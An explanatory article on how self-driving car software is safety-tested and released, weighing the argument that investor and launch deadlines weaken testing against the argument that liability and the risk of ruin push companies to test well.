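# Commercial deadlines and safety testing in the self-driving industry

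## How self-driving software is tested and who decides when it is released

Self-driving cars are road vehicles in which software does some or all of the driving. In 1995 a car from NavLab, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, travelled 2,800 miles to San Diego with hands off the steering wheel for 98% of the way. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on the safety of such cars for more than 25 years, told Congress that the industry had since spent perhaps $100 billion on the remaining 2% (*Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, 2023). Google started its own project in 2009 and later turned it into Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Competitors have included Uber, General Motors, Tesla, Hyundai and Aurora.

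Much of the money came from investors or from a parent company, which owns or controls the self-driving unit and funds it. Funders who spend that much want launch dates, while testers want enough time to test the cars, and it is hard to say how much that is. Whether the dates weaken the tests depends a good deal on what the tests consist of and who can declare them finished.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

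A driver assistance system steers and brakes while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. An automated driving system does all the driving within set limits, and no human needs to watch. SAE International, the engineering body whose scale the industry uses, places driver assistance of this kind at Level 2 and automated driving at Levels 3 to 5. Level 3 still requires a person to take over when the system signals, but Level 4 does not. A system's operating limits are the roads, speeds, weather and hours it is designed and approved for. A robotaxi is a car that people hire for rides, driven by an automated driving system or by software meant to become one.

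If a driver assistance system steers towards a barrier, the human driver has to correct it and is held responsible for the crash if they don't. It is less clear in practice who is responsible when no human is at the wheel, although the company behind the software is the obvious candidate. Koopman warned of a "moral crumple zone", in which human drivers take the blame for crashes that faulty technology caused. He told Congress that one company was promising customers they could play video games on the dashboard while its forthcoming car drove, yet would not commit to accepting responsibility for a crash during the game. In 2023 he was still asking legislators to state in law that the manufacturer of an automated vehicle owes other road users a duty of care.

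The distinction also changes what a test has to show. A maker of driver assistance can release software that errs fairly often, provided drivers stay alert enough to correct it, though people grow complacent when a machine does most of the work. An automated driving system has no such backup, so if a sensor or a computer fails, the system itself must bring the car to a safe stop. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) accordingly describes the removal of the human as the step that Waymo examines in the greatest detail.

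### The stages of testing

Safety validation is the testing and analysis meant to show that a system is safe enough to release. The stages are roughly simulation, a closed track, public roads with a human at the wheel, a small launch without one, and expansion. Companies constantly return to earlier stages because they recreate unexpected events from the road in simulation.

Simulation lets engineers test the software cheaply and without risk to anyone. They run it against virtual traffic that they take from logs of earlier drives, take from track sessions, or invent. In a scenario test, the software faces a particular emergency, and Waymo compares its response with that of a model of an attentive human driver. In a simulated deployment, the software drives old routes again from the logs, and engineers count the collisions it would have had. In 2020 Waymo was simulating millions of driverless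 miles every day, so it could match in days the 20 million miles its cars had driven on real roads since 2009.

Every simulated collision rests on a guess about how other people would behave. If the new software brakes where the old software did not, engineers must model how the driver behind would react. Scoring also involves choices. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues explained in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025) that Waymo grades emergency scenarios in groups, each with its own minimum score, so the software can do worse than the model of a human driver in one scenario and still pass the group. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes the tests Waymo ran before it offered driverless rides in San Francisco and Phoenix. The emergencies in those tests begin when somebody else does something unexpected, so mistakes that the software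 starts by itself need other tests.

Engineers test real cars on closed tracks, partly to check the simulator. A real car that brakes hard should stop where the simulated one does. Engineers can also disable a steering or braking component to see whether the backup takes over, which would be too dangerous in traffic. Every run requires land, cars and crew, and testers find only the problems they thought to stage.

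Testing on public roads exposes the software to problems nobody thought of. A safety driver, an employee whom official reports also call a vehicle operator, watches the software and takes over when it errs. Each takeover, called an intervention, prevents anyone from seeing what the car would have done, so Waymo's engineers simulate the seconds that follow. This method is more credible than pure simulation because the software was really driving for nearly all of the trip.

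Road testing is also slow. Waymo took eleven years to drive its first 20 million miles, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat, according to Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*. Each car tested this way needs a paid employee who can stay alert through long uneventful stretches, so Waymo runs a programme to manage fatigue. Other road users share the risk. Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, told Congress that real-world driving is essential for making the cars safer but exposes people to the dangers the cars should reduce.

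Tesla announced a cheaper variant in 2016, which it calls "shadow" mode. A customer drives while the software makes its own decisions without carrying them out, and engineers look for cases where those decisions differ from the driver's. Kalra told the committee that with a large fleet of customers' cars, this could compress decades of testing into weeks or months, but nobody had yet validated it as a test of safety. A company with no cars in customers' hands may not be able to use it.

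The next stage is to remove the safety driver. Waymo first did this on a public road in 2015 and expanded slowly. By September 2020, only 74,000 of its 20 million miles were driverless. Early that year, its Arizona service gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5 to 10%, or 50 to 200, had no human driver. A launch this small reveals problems that a safety driver would have masked. Koopman listed robotaxis that ran over pressurized fire hoses, dragged downed power lines along the street and blocked emergency vehicles. The company saves a driver's wages, but it has to pay for remote staff and vehicle recovery and bears the full consequences of an error, while collecting very few fares.

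Expansion repeats the process with more cars and wider operating limits. For example, the 2022 launch limits in San Francisco and Phoenix excluded freeways. Waymo now caps the total mileage of each release, divides that mileage among cities according to how well it understands each one, and rolls out new software to the fleet in phases. The cars accumulate miles fast enough to reveal rare events only at this stage, when they are already in service.

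### Why road miles cannot prove safety before launch

An obvious way to test self-driving cars is to drive them until they have a long enough record to show how safe they are. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the nonprofit research organisation RAND, calculated how long that would take.

Suppose that a car has a probability *r* of a fatal crash in any given mile. The chance that it drives *n* miles in a row without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which for a very small *r* is almost exactly e^(−*rn*). Testers who want to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r* need a clean run so long that a car with rate *r* would manage it no more than one time in twenty. So they set e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 and solve for *n*:

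*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r*

The numerator is very nearly 3, so the number of miles needed is about 3 divided by the event's rate. Rarer events therefore require more miles of driving.

In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so *r* is 0.0000000109 and *n* is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year (100 × 25 × 24 × 365), so they would need about 12.5 years to reach *n*. Putting a safety driver in each car would take 11 million paid hours.

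The rate has hardly changed since. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets vehicle safety rules and orders recalls, estimated the rate for all of 2025 at 1.10 in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). Its latest figure, from the November 2026 release *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 for January to June 2026.

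| US deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 (2013, RAND's example) | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| 1.10 (2025) | 272 million | 12.4 years |
| 1.02 (first half of 2026) | 294 million | 13.4 years |

The full-year rate is the fairer comparison because the rate for the first half of a year is usually lower; in 2025 it was 1.05. With either rate, the test gets longer as human driving gets safer. The choice of state can also make it longer. NHTSA estimated 1.50 deaths per 100 million miles in Arizona for 2025 and 0.57 in Massachusetts. By the same formula, a company would need about 200 million miles without a death to match Arizona drivers and 526 million to match Massachusetts drivers.

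RAND's figure of 275 million miles is optimistic because it assumes no deaths during the test. A single death raises it to about 435 million. Showing with 95% confidence that a car is 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. A test of that length would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

A fleet of 3,000 cars driving at RAND's pace would finish the 275 million miles in five months. But before launch each car needs a safety driver, whose interventions make it harder to tell how safe the software is on its own. A company that removes the safety drivers has already launched. Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes far fewer miles. RAND put the injury rate for human drivers at 77 per 100 million miles, and 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the hundred cars could drive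 in two months, would show that a system does no worse. Road testing before launch can therefore provide real evidence about ordinary crashes, but very little about deaths. Even 20 million miles without a death, as many miles as Waymo had driven by 2020, would rule out only death rates above 15 per 100 million miles, roughly fourteen times the human rate.

Those 20 million miles were also driven by more than one version of the software. The formula holds only while *r* stays the same, and each software update may change it. If RAND's hundred cars received new software every month, each version would drive 1.8 million miles before it was replaced. Miles driven by earlier versions are still useful evidence, since most of the code may be unchanged, but someone has to decide how much weight to give them. Favarò and colleagues described Waymo's practice as combining test data from the new version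 with road data from earlier ones that "remain behaviorally relevant", with the level of confidence depending on how much has changed. Engineers also compare each version with the last to catch anything that has got worse. For the same reason, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) called for validation that continues after approval and gives early warning when an updated car no longer behaves as it did when it was approved.

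### Who decides

If no test can settle in advance whether a car is safe enough, releasing it is a judgement. The usual standard in the industry is "absence of unreasonable risk", and people can reasonably disagree about what that means. Some risk will always remain, as *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) observed, so society has to decide how much to accept. Kalra argued that waiting for near-perfect cars would also lead to deaths. Comparing cars with human drivers also requires choosing a standard of driving. Webb and colleagues rejected an ordinary driving test as too low a bar, and thought a car should do more than avoid the errors of drunk or distracted drivers. Waymo compares itself with a competent, safe driver, though its engineers conceded that nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to define one.

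Companies increasingly set out the judgement in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim, such as that the car is safe enough to carry passengers in Phoenix without a driver, and breaks it into narrower claims until each one rests on something a reader can check, such as a test result or a record that the company followed a procedure. Readers can then challenge any step in the argument. UL 4600, a standard of which Koopman is the primary author, follows this approach without prescribing how a company should design or test its cars. A safety case can still be wrong, and a team that already knows the conclusion its employer wants may argue for it persuasively. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, partly to reduce confirmation bias, but both groups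 work under the company's direction.

Waymo has published more than most companies about how it decides when to release software. In *Safe to Deploy* (2025), it said that its account was the first this detailed from any company in the field, and that the industry had no consensus on how to judge readiness. Waymo reviews twelve criteria before each release that affects safety and before it adds a new area or vehicle. One compares the predicted rate of collisions, sorted by severity, with a human benchmark. Another covers conduct around pedestrians and cyclists, and a third covers stopping where the car should not. Several others cover process, such as whether engineers have finished their hazard analyses or resolved known safety problems on time.

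The decision then passes through three levels, according to Favarò and colleagues. A technical expert responsible for each testing method proposes its targets and reports how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which in 2020 consisted of executives from safety, engineering and product, approves both the targets and the release. It can also approve a release with conditions, such as fewer miles, a slower rollout or no driving in dense fog.

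Waymo sets its targets before each review, which makes it harder to lower them for a version that has just missed them. According to Waymo's paper, nobody can yet combine the twelve results into one number because the risks are so different, so the board makes an overall judgment. Failing one criterion does not automatically block a release, although single events have blocked releases in the past. The paper does not include the targets, so outsiders cannot tell how strict they are. The executives responsible for the product, who presumably feel the most pressure to meet a launch date, help decide whether the car has met the targets.

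Release decisions also depend on people above those who formally sign off. The chief executive typically appoints the executives who approve releases and sets their budget and timetable. In a company without a body like the Safety Board, the chief executive can end up making the decision alone. A board of directors oversees the chief executive, and in a subsidiary, so does the parent company's board. Directors rarely read test results, but they approve spending, and they can ask for a launch by a certain quarter or replace the chief executive. Waymo's published tiers are all within the company and include no stated role for the directors of its parent, Alphabet. Waymo's stated rule is to delay a version that is not ready, and the consequences of the delay fall on people more senior than those who found the problem.

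### Self-certification and permits

No US federal agency has to approve a car before it goes on sale or enters service. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect emerges later. The standards mostly cover equipment. One requires a brake pedal, but the Department of Transportation has proposed dropping that requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The standards do not cover how well the software drives. Koopman pointed out this gap in 2023, and federal officials were still working to fill it in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In Europe, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale or enters service. Some American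 states also require permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves driverless testing and deployment within stated operating limits, and the state's Public Utilities Commission oversees passenger service. When the department approved a change to Waymo's limits in November 2025, Waymo therefore also had to file with the commission. Other states require much less, and a company can choose where to begin.

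## The case that deadlines weaken safety testing

American companies mostly decide for themselves when a self-driving car is ready, so critics look closely at the companies' motives besides safety. Koopman told Congress in 2023 that there was "tremendous financial and competitive pressure to deploy the technology as fast as possible". He thought that because so few rules covered how the software drives, companies had a huge incentive to cut corners and hope to stay lucky until the next milestone and the next round of funding. The argument starts with how self-driving companies in general raise money, though critics usually cite Uber, Cruise and Tesla.

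### Short-term business plans

Koopman accepts part of the industry's reasoning, that a company planning to build and run self-driving cars for decades must make them reasonably safe to stay in business. But in *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022), an extract from his book *How Safe is Safe Enough?*, he worries about companies with shorter-term plans.

Traditional venture capital can commit a company to having a product in five years, which Koopman calls far too aggressive for self-driving cars on a large scale. Google's project was eleven years old in 2020 and still did almost all its driving with a person at the wheel. A company that runs late can raise more money, but new investors will want to see progress, and removing the human driver is one of the most convincing ways to show it.

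Investors also need a way to get their money out, such as listing the company on the stock market, merging it with a listed shell company or selling it to a competitor. According to Koopman, investors have historically earned more from these exits for what the cars seem able to do than for how safe they are, so thorough safety work before the sale mostly benefits the next owner. Spending that gives an impression of safety, which he calls "safety theater", can bring a good return. He warns that outsiders cannot easily tell it from real safety work unless the company commits to industry standards.

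This argument doesn't assume that anyone is dishonest. Koopman thinks many engineers sincerely want to make roads safer, and founders from research or consumer software may believe that a car becomes safe once its bugs are fixed. He also grants that some companies will resist the pressure better than others, but he expects outcomes to follow incentives unless internal controls and government oversight prevent it.

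*The Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Governance Problem* (2022) presents the argument as a thought experiment. It is the first week of December, and investors will close a start-up unless one of its cars drives on a public road without a driver by the end of the month. The company has no safety case and perhaps no safety engineers. Test drives have gone well, and the chief executive guesses that there is a five-in-six chance nobody will get hurt and that a death is very unlikely. No regulator can interfere. If the demonstration succeeds, the chief executive could make $1 billion from a share listing the next year. If the chief executive cancels it, the company folds and everyone loses their jobs.

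Koopman concludes that going ahead is clearly the best financial bet, and some arithmetic shows how lopsided it is. Suppose that an injury would end the company and also cost the chief executive $5 million in person, which is harsher than Koopman assumes. The expected gain from going ahead, in millions of dollars, is

(5/6 × 1,000) − (1/6 × 5) ≈ 832

The chief executive gains nothing by cancelling. Going ahead and cancelling would be worth the same to the chief executive only if a crash cost him or her $5 billion. If a crash cost $5 million, going ahead would remain the better choice until the chance of success fell to about one in 200.

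Another three weeks of tests might lower the estimate from five in six to one in two, but a chief executive who cared only about money would still go ahead. If no result can change the decision, further testing looks like a waste of time.

Economists use the term moral hazard when people take undue risks because somebody else will bear the consequences. Morris, Maddalon and Miner, of NASA's Langley Research Center, applied the idea to owners who introduce autonomous systems without accepting full responsibility when those systems go wrong. In Koopman's story, pedestrians bear the risk. He chose the numbers and ruled out further negotiation with the investors, who in practice might prefer a late demonstration to the company's failure. The story only explains why somebody might gamble, though Koopman remarks that people who follow the industry may find it "not entirely hypothetical".

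### Demonstrations in place of tests

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor then at Duke University, criticized the tests themselves. In her 2016 Senate testimony, *Hands Off*, she supported research on self-driving cars but described "a rush to field systems that are absolutely not ready for widespread deployment". Google was then advertising 2 million accident-free miles. Cummings pointed out that New York's taxis drove that far in a day and a half, and she saw the claim as a sign of a wider problem in robotics, "where demonstrations are substituted for rigorous testing".

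A company giving a demonstration can pick a route and a time of day that suit the car, but rigorous testers look for conditions in which it will fail. Cummings listed several that engineers already knew about, including drizzle, standing water, out-of-date maps and a police officer directing traffic by hand. She wanted companies to test for these and publish the results so that outside experts could check them. She compared the cars with airliners, which may not land automatically until the aviation regulator has approved the test evidence.

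Two years later she told The Washington Times (2018) that "the companies are rushing" and needed to focus more on testing. In a more recent podcast, Center for Auto Safety's *Missy Cummings*, she still criticised the lack of functional safety testing, which checks that a car stays safe when a part malfunctions.

In 2016 Cummings told the senators that the companies' testing was "woefully deficient", or at least that they were not publishing their plans and data. Her description no longer fits the whole industry because Waymo has since published papers, but at companies that publish less, outsiders still have trouble telling whether the testing is poor or just unpublished.

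The campaign group Consumer Watchdog also accused developers of using public highways as private laboratories. Streetsblog USA's *BRAKE TIME* (2019) reported a warning from Robbie Miller, a former Uber executive, that companies were endangering pedestrians by racking up test miles on public streets. Miller objected to too much road testing, and a company in a hurry may well do more, because miles are easy to count and announce.

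### Where the pressure comes from

Investors in a private company often release money in stages. Suppose a start-up has enough cash to last until June and will receive another $200 million once it carries a paying passenger without a safety driver. Lawyers can write that condition into a contract because everyone will know whether the ride took place. "Safe enough" is much harder to write into a contract, so investors tend to tie funding to events such as a first driverless ride.

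A public company's share price creates similar pressure to meet deadlines. An executive tells analysts to expect a launch in the autumn, investors buy shares on that basis, and the shares fall if the launch is delayed. Cheddar's *Autonomous vehicles face existential questions of safety vs speed* described technology firms and established carmakers as under pressure from investors to show off progress or risk looking like has-beens.

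A parent company can be more patient than a venture fund because it doesn't need to sell its stake. But suppose it includes revenue from 2,000 robotaxis in its growth plan. The factory orders parts, a property team leases depots, and the finance department gives shareholders a forecast. If testers then ask for six more months, they disrupt all of these plans. The self-driving unit may also have no other source of funding.

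Executives feel this pressure from above and add some of their own. An executive's shares or bonus may depend on a launch, as in Koopman's story, where the money is enough to tempt almost anyone. Even without a bonus, an executive may have promised the date in public or watched a rival launch first. Unlike an investor, an executive can call the head of testing and ask why the work is taking so long.

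### How pressure could reach the testers

Research on ordinary software gives some reason to think that deadlines affect testing. Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues reviewed 102 papers in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019). Among those that measured results, nine found lower quality under time pressure and three found the opposite, on weak evidence. Hurried developers usually spent less time on reviews, testing and documentation. Yet moderate pressure made people more efficient, and one study of company projects found no increase in defects on faster schedules. The review covers software work in general, so it doesn't show what happens at a company that tests cars on public roads.

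A company can speed up road testing by putting one safety driver in each car instead of two. Suppose it has promised its directors a million test miles by October and is on course for half of that. Its 80 safety drivers work in pairs, with one watching the road and the other watching the software. If managers split the pairs, they can put twice as many cars on the road for the same wages. Each driver then does both jobs, and nobody else is in the car to notice when the driver's attention drifts.

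For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers who had worked for eight companies in China. The drivers and their companies sometimes had different preferences about taking over from the software. The researchers concluded that drivers were bearing risks that had built up elsewhere in the industry. However, the interviews dealt with the drivers' work and well-being, and don't show that launch dates caused these problems.

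Engineers might also tune the software for a smooth ride. This is sensible, since a car that brakes for every plastic bag annoys its passengers and may get hit from behind. But suppose investors are coming for a ride on Friday, and engineers set the software to brake only when it is at least 60% confident that it sees a pedestrian, up from 30%. The car no longer brakes for bags, or for a person in dark clothes whom the software rates at 45%. Rerunning the pedestrian tests would take two weeks, so the team postpones them until after the visit. Meanwhile, the cars are on public roads with settings that nobody has tested properly.

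Easy measures, such as the popular miles per intervention, can mislead a company even when nobody changes the software. Suppose safety drivers intervene once every 200 miles downtown and once every 5,000 miles in the suburbs, and the fleet drives 100,000 miles a month.

| Miles downtown | Miles in suburbs | Interventions | Miles per intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 260 | 385 |
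| 10,000 | 90,000 | 68 | 1,471 |

The company makes its intervention figure almost four times better by moving most of its cars to the suburbs, but it learns much less about the streets where the software performs poorly. Managers could also improve the figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous. People on both sides of the argument have reason to distrust the figure. California requires companies to report interventions, and one commentator used the reports to argue for slowing the industry down. R Street Institute's *Slowing down driverless cars would be a fatal mistake* (2018) replied that he had read far too much into limited data.

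A company that expands before it fixes known faults will encounter them more often. If a robotaxi blocks an emergency vehicle once every 20,000 miles and each car drives 100 miles a day, a fleet of 50 cars will do this once every four days, and a manager may reasonably call it rare. A fleet of 500 will do it five times every two days. Koopman, in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, expects every tenfold increase in a fleet to turn some oddities into real problems and to reveal new ones. He complained that companies were adding cars that could not yet reliably drive on the correct side of the road, and he blamed firms that were "too busy meeting" their performance targets to take the disruption seriously. He was willing to excuse mistakes that nobody could have foreseen. Some rare faults only appear in a large fleet, so companies cannot entirely avoid expanding with unknown faults, and his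 objection is stronger when a company already has reports of the problem.

Managers may also soften those reports as they pass them up. For example, a tester might find that the software loses track of cyclists in low sun and mark the problem as severe. A team leader with a launch deadline might then change the label to "monitoring", and the head of engineering might tell the executives that the company has closed 140 of its 143 severe problems, without mentioning that some were only relabeled. Although everyone passed on a report, the executives who approve the launch would never hear about the cyclists.

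Kuutila and colleagues describe a study that followed an internet start-up for 19 months as it grew from four students into a $125 million company and then went bankrupt. By the end, its leaders were dismissing valid objections because they valued quick decisions over good ones. The review also includes a study that found less communication between developers and testers under time pressure. In an experiment, however, people short of time were more willing to report bad news. Deadlines may make testers more willing to raise problems while making managers less willing to listen, but the review does not settle this.

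### What the critics have to prove

Critics who claim that a deadline weakened testing and hurt somebody have to show four things: that the deadline created pressure, that the pressure changed a decision about testing, that the decision made the testing weaker, and that someone was hurt as a result. It is easy to mistake evidence of one step for evidence of the next.

| Link | Good evidence | Evidence that falls short |
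|---|---|---|
| There was pressure | A funding condition, forecast or bonus tied to a launch date | The company had investors |
| It changed a decision about testing | Minutes or messages that give the date as the reason | Managers cut a test shortly before launch |
| Testing became weaker | Signs that testers would now miss faults they used to catch | Fewer miles, tests or staff |
| Harm followed | An analysis tracing an injury to a fault that the old testing would probably have caught | A crash some time later |

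Commercial pressure is the easiest thing for critics to show, but it proves the least, because companies that test well have investors too. To show that pressure changed a decision, critics need some idea of what the company would have done without the deadline. Suppose that a test plan lists 400 scenarios in March, the chief executive brings the launch forward in April, and the plan lists 250 in May. That would suggest that the company cut tests to meet the new date, and an email giving the date as the reason would be much stronger evidence.

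The shorter plan might still be good if the 150 missing scenarios were near-duplicates. In an experiment that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed, each hurried tester found fewer faults but more per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers working separately could find roughly as many faults as unhurried ones with 59% less effort. So critics have to show which faults the shorter plan would miss.

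Harm is the hardest link to establish, because the injury must come from one of those faults. If a company drops its cyclist tests and one of its cars then hits a parked lorry, the missing tests probably had nothing to do with the crash. Weak testing may also hurt nobody for a while. At Koopman's odds of five in six, a company would have a 58% chance of holding three demonstrations without an injury. A short clean record is therefore poor evidence of good testing.

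Critics may not have a full list of crashes. In *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency* (2023), Koopman found that 31 of the 39 crashes Cruise reported to NHTSA for July and August 2023 did not appear in California's records. Cruise may have been within the rules, since California required these reports for testing but not for commercial service.

### How far to trust each kind of source

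Most of the evidence about testing decisions is inside the companies. *My Precious Crash Data (2025)* used interviews with twelve insiders from twelve organisations to learn why companies hold on to safety-critical data. Anyone studying a particular launch usually has to rely on what an investigation, lawsuit or leak has made public.

Official findings deserve the most weight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and makes recommendations but cannot issue rules, can demand records and question employees. Its investigators are usually strongest on how a crash happened and may spend much less time on why the company chose its launch date.

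Internal emails and test plans from before a crash are valuable because the people who wrote them did not yet know what would happen. Such documents can be better evidence of why managers cut a test than an official report. But outsiders tend to see only the documents that a lawyer or leaker picked, and one engineer's angry email does not show what the managers decided.

A sworn allegation is weaker evidence than these. A former employee who lies under oath risks prosecution, but may also be seeking damages, and the company may not yet have answered. Many claims in lawsuits come from lawyers and are unsworn, so they deserve less weight. A named person who talks to the press, as Miller did, is not under oath either, but readers can at least look into that person's job and motives.

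Unnamed insiders are the weakest source of evidence that deadlines weaken safety testing. They may be telling the truth and have good reason to stay anonymous, but readers cannot check what they were in a position to know. Their accounts are more useful when a reporter has seen supporting documents or has spoken to several people who did not get the story from one another.

Reports that companies commission from outside firms are harder to assess as evidence. The investigators may get excellent access, but the company can limit what they look into. Cruise published two such reports after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) points out that both excluded safety engineering and operational safety practices from their scope. Any lack of criticism of Cruise's safety engineering in those reports therefore doesn't show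 that it was sound.

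## The case that companies have strong reasons to test well

The executives who want an early launch also have to run the company afterwards. If their cars hurt people, the executives can lose passengers, permits and perhaps the whole business. Defenders of the industry therefore argue that the profit motive also favours careful testing.

The companies' main spokesman in Washington is Jeff Farrah, head of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association. Its members include Waymo, Aurora, Motional and Amazon's Zoox, but not Tesla. In *Looking Under the Hood* (2025), Farrah told a House subcommittee that improving road safety was the industry's "primary goal", and pointed to more than 39,000 deaths on American roads in 2024. In *Hit the Road, Mac* (February 2026), he told senators that companies had to earn and keep the public's trust. He also asked Congress to require every company to write a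 safety case and show it to NHTSA on request.

A company that planned to skimp on testing would have little reason to ask for that. But under the proposal, companies would still certify their own cars. Farrah represents the companies and did not discuss investors or launch dates, so his testimony is better evidence of what they say than of how they behave when a launch is late.

### One crash can end a company

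A robotaxi company's cars all run much the same software, so in a sense, as *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) puts it, they have the same driver. If one car hits a pedestrian, regulators have reason to worry about the whole fleet, and the company can't just dismiss a careless driver as a taxi firm could. All its income is then at risk, which by 2026 could be a large amount, since the market leader was giving more than 400,000 rides a week. Defenders can also point to Cruise, which investors valued at more than $30 billion in 2022 and which General Motors shut down as a robotaxi business after the 2023 crash.

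How much this should worry an executive depends on what the company has to lose. Let *V* be the value of the company, *p* the amount by which more testing would lower the chance of a ruinous crash, and *D* the cost of the delay. Waiting makes financial sense when

*p* × *V* > *D*

If a company is worth $30 billion and more testing lowers its chance of ruin by two percentage points, the testing is worth $600 million, enough to cover a long delay. For a start-up worth $200 million, the same reduction is worth only $4 million. If the start-up would also run out of money while it waited, *D* is as large as *V*, and no improvement in safety can make the delay worthwhile. Koopman's imaginary start-up, with its end-of-December deadline, is in this position. The argument from ruin is therefore strong for companies with plenty of money but weak for those that are nearly broke.

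A crash also hurts companies that had nothing to do with it. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra warned that a backlash against one crash, even by a fairly safe car, could halt the industry. That gives the whole industry a strong reason to test carefully. But a company that cuts corners bears only part of this damage. The rest falls on its competitors, who can lobby for common standards, as Farrah does, but can't inspect each other's test results.

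Executives may also see Cruise's downfall as a reason to be honest after a crash, and only indirectly as a reason to test more before one. *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, a 2026 article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, describes Cruise's settlement and fine as "trivial sums" and blames its downfall on a lack of candour with regulators, at a time when General Motors had already lost more than $10 billion on it.

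### Who pays when no human drives

A company that removes the human driver can no longer blame one for a crash. Walker Smith (2017) told developers of automated driving to care about liability because they would be the defendants in injury cases.

A lawsuit over driver assistance gives some idea of how much a crash can cost a company. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot went through a flashing red light and a stop sign in Florida at about 60 miles per hour, killing Naibel Benavides and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Changing Lanes, the jury in 2025 put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $42.5 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. If there had been no driver to share the blame, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million in addition to the punitive damages.

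Waymo accepts legal responsibility for its software in every city where it operates. Changing Lanes argues that a company confident in its cars will do this willingly, so regulators should treat a refusal as a warning. Accepting responsibility is a useful signal, but a weaker one from a small company. A start-up with $20 million in the bank can promise to pay for every crash, but without enough insurance it couldn't pay even one verdict like Tesla's.

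Lawsuits could also make it risky to put a deadline ahead of a test. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, list things that make jurors less sympathetic to manufacturers, including hindsight, overstated safety and secrecy. If an engineer writes in May that the pedestrian tests are unfinished, a manager replies that the launch date can't move, and a car kills a pedestrian in June, those emails would probably hurt the company's defence. But Marchant and Bazzi also list a manufacturer's cost-benefit analysis among the things that count against it. A cautious company might respond by testing more, or it might just tell its staff to write less down.

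Some lawyers have worried that liability is too strong. Marchant and Rachel Lindor (2012) thought it could limit manufacturers even if their cars reduced crashes. Johnson (2021) thought mass lawsuits were unlikely to threaten developers' existence. He opposed replacing most lawsuits with a compensation fund, partly because a fund might weaken the incentive to make cars safer. In *Driven to Safety* (2017), the American Association for Justice favoured strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The association represents trial lawyers, who earn money from such cases, but that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

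*The End of Accidents* (Wansley, 2021) gives the most detailed reply to the argument from liability. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who was general counsel of the self-driving start-up nuTonomy from 2016 to 2019, found that the most advanced cars rarely caused crashes but often failed to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes. Courts reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was also negligent, so companies save little by preventing such crashes.

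For example, a $10 million programme of testing and repairs might prevent 20 crashes that would each do $1 million of damage. If the company would have to pay for 30% of the damage, the programme would save it only $6 million, so it would lose money by running the programme. If it would have to pay for all the damage, the programme would save it $20 million and be worthwhile. Wansley therefore wants companies to pay for every crash in which their cars touch anyone or anything, whoever was at fault.

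Lawsuits are also slow. The verdict in the Tesla case came six years after the crash. A start-up that is short of cash may not exist by the time a jury hears about its testing, and its executives may have moved on. Liability is therefore a stronger reason for caution at a company that expects to be solvent in ten years.

### Patient parents

Companies with rich owners are the most likely to survive that long. In *Moonshots*, Wansley (2022) explains why ordinary investors are badly suited to funding self-driving cars. Venture capital funds usually last only ten years and give start-ups money in stages of 12 to 24 months. Koopman worries about their hurry to sell. Shareholders in a large public company can in principle wait longer, but they can't easily tell whether a project with no customers is making progress or wasting their money. Managers who expect shareholders to be suspicious avoid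 such projects.

Several companies tried to solve the problem with what Wansley calls a "venture carveout", a private company with one or two public parents, outside investors, and employees who own shares in the project itself. He gives Cruise, Waymo, Argo and Motional as examples. A carmaker has a reason to persist through delays because self-driving cars might one day destroy its main business. Outside investors such as Microsoft and Walmart wanted to learn about the technology as well as make money.

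Cruise's agreement with its investors shows how a contract could allow for patience. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, promised more money once Cruise's managers decided that the company was reasonably likely to be ready for driverless service. They could decide this "at any time", so they had no deadline to meet. In a summary of *Moonshots* (2022) for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Wansley described Cruise as "partially, but not fully, insulated from shareholder pressure".

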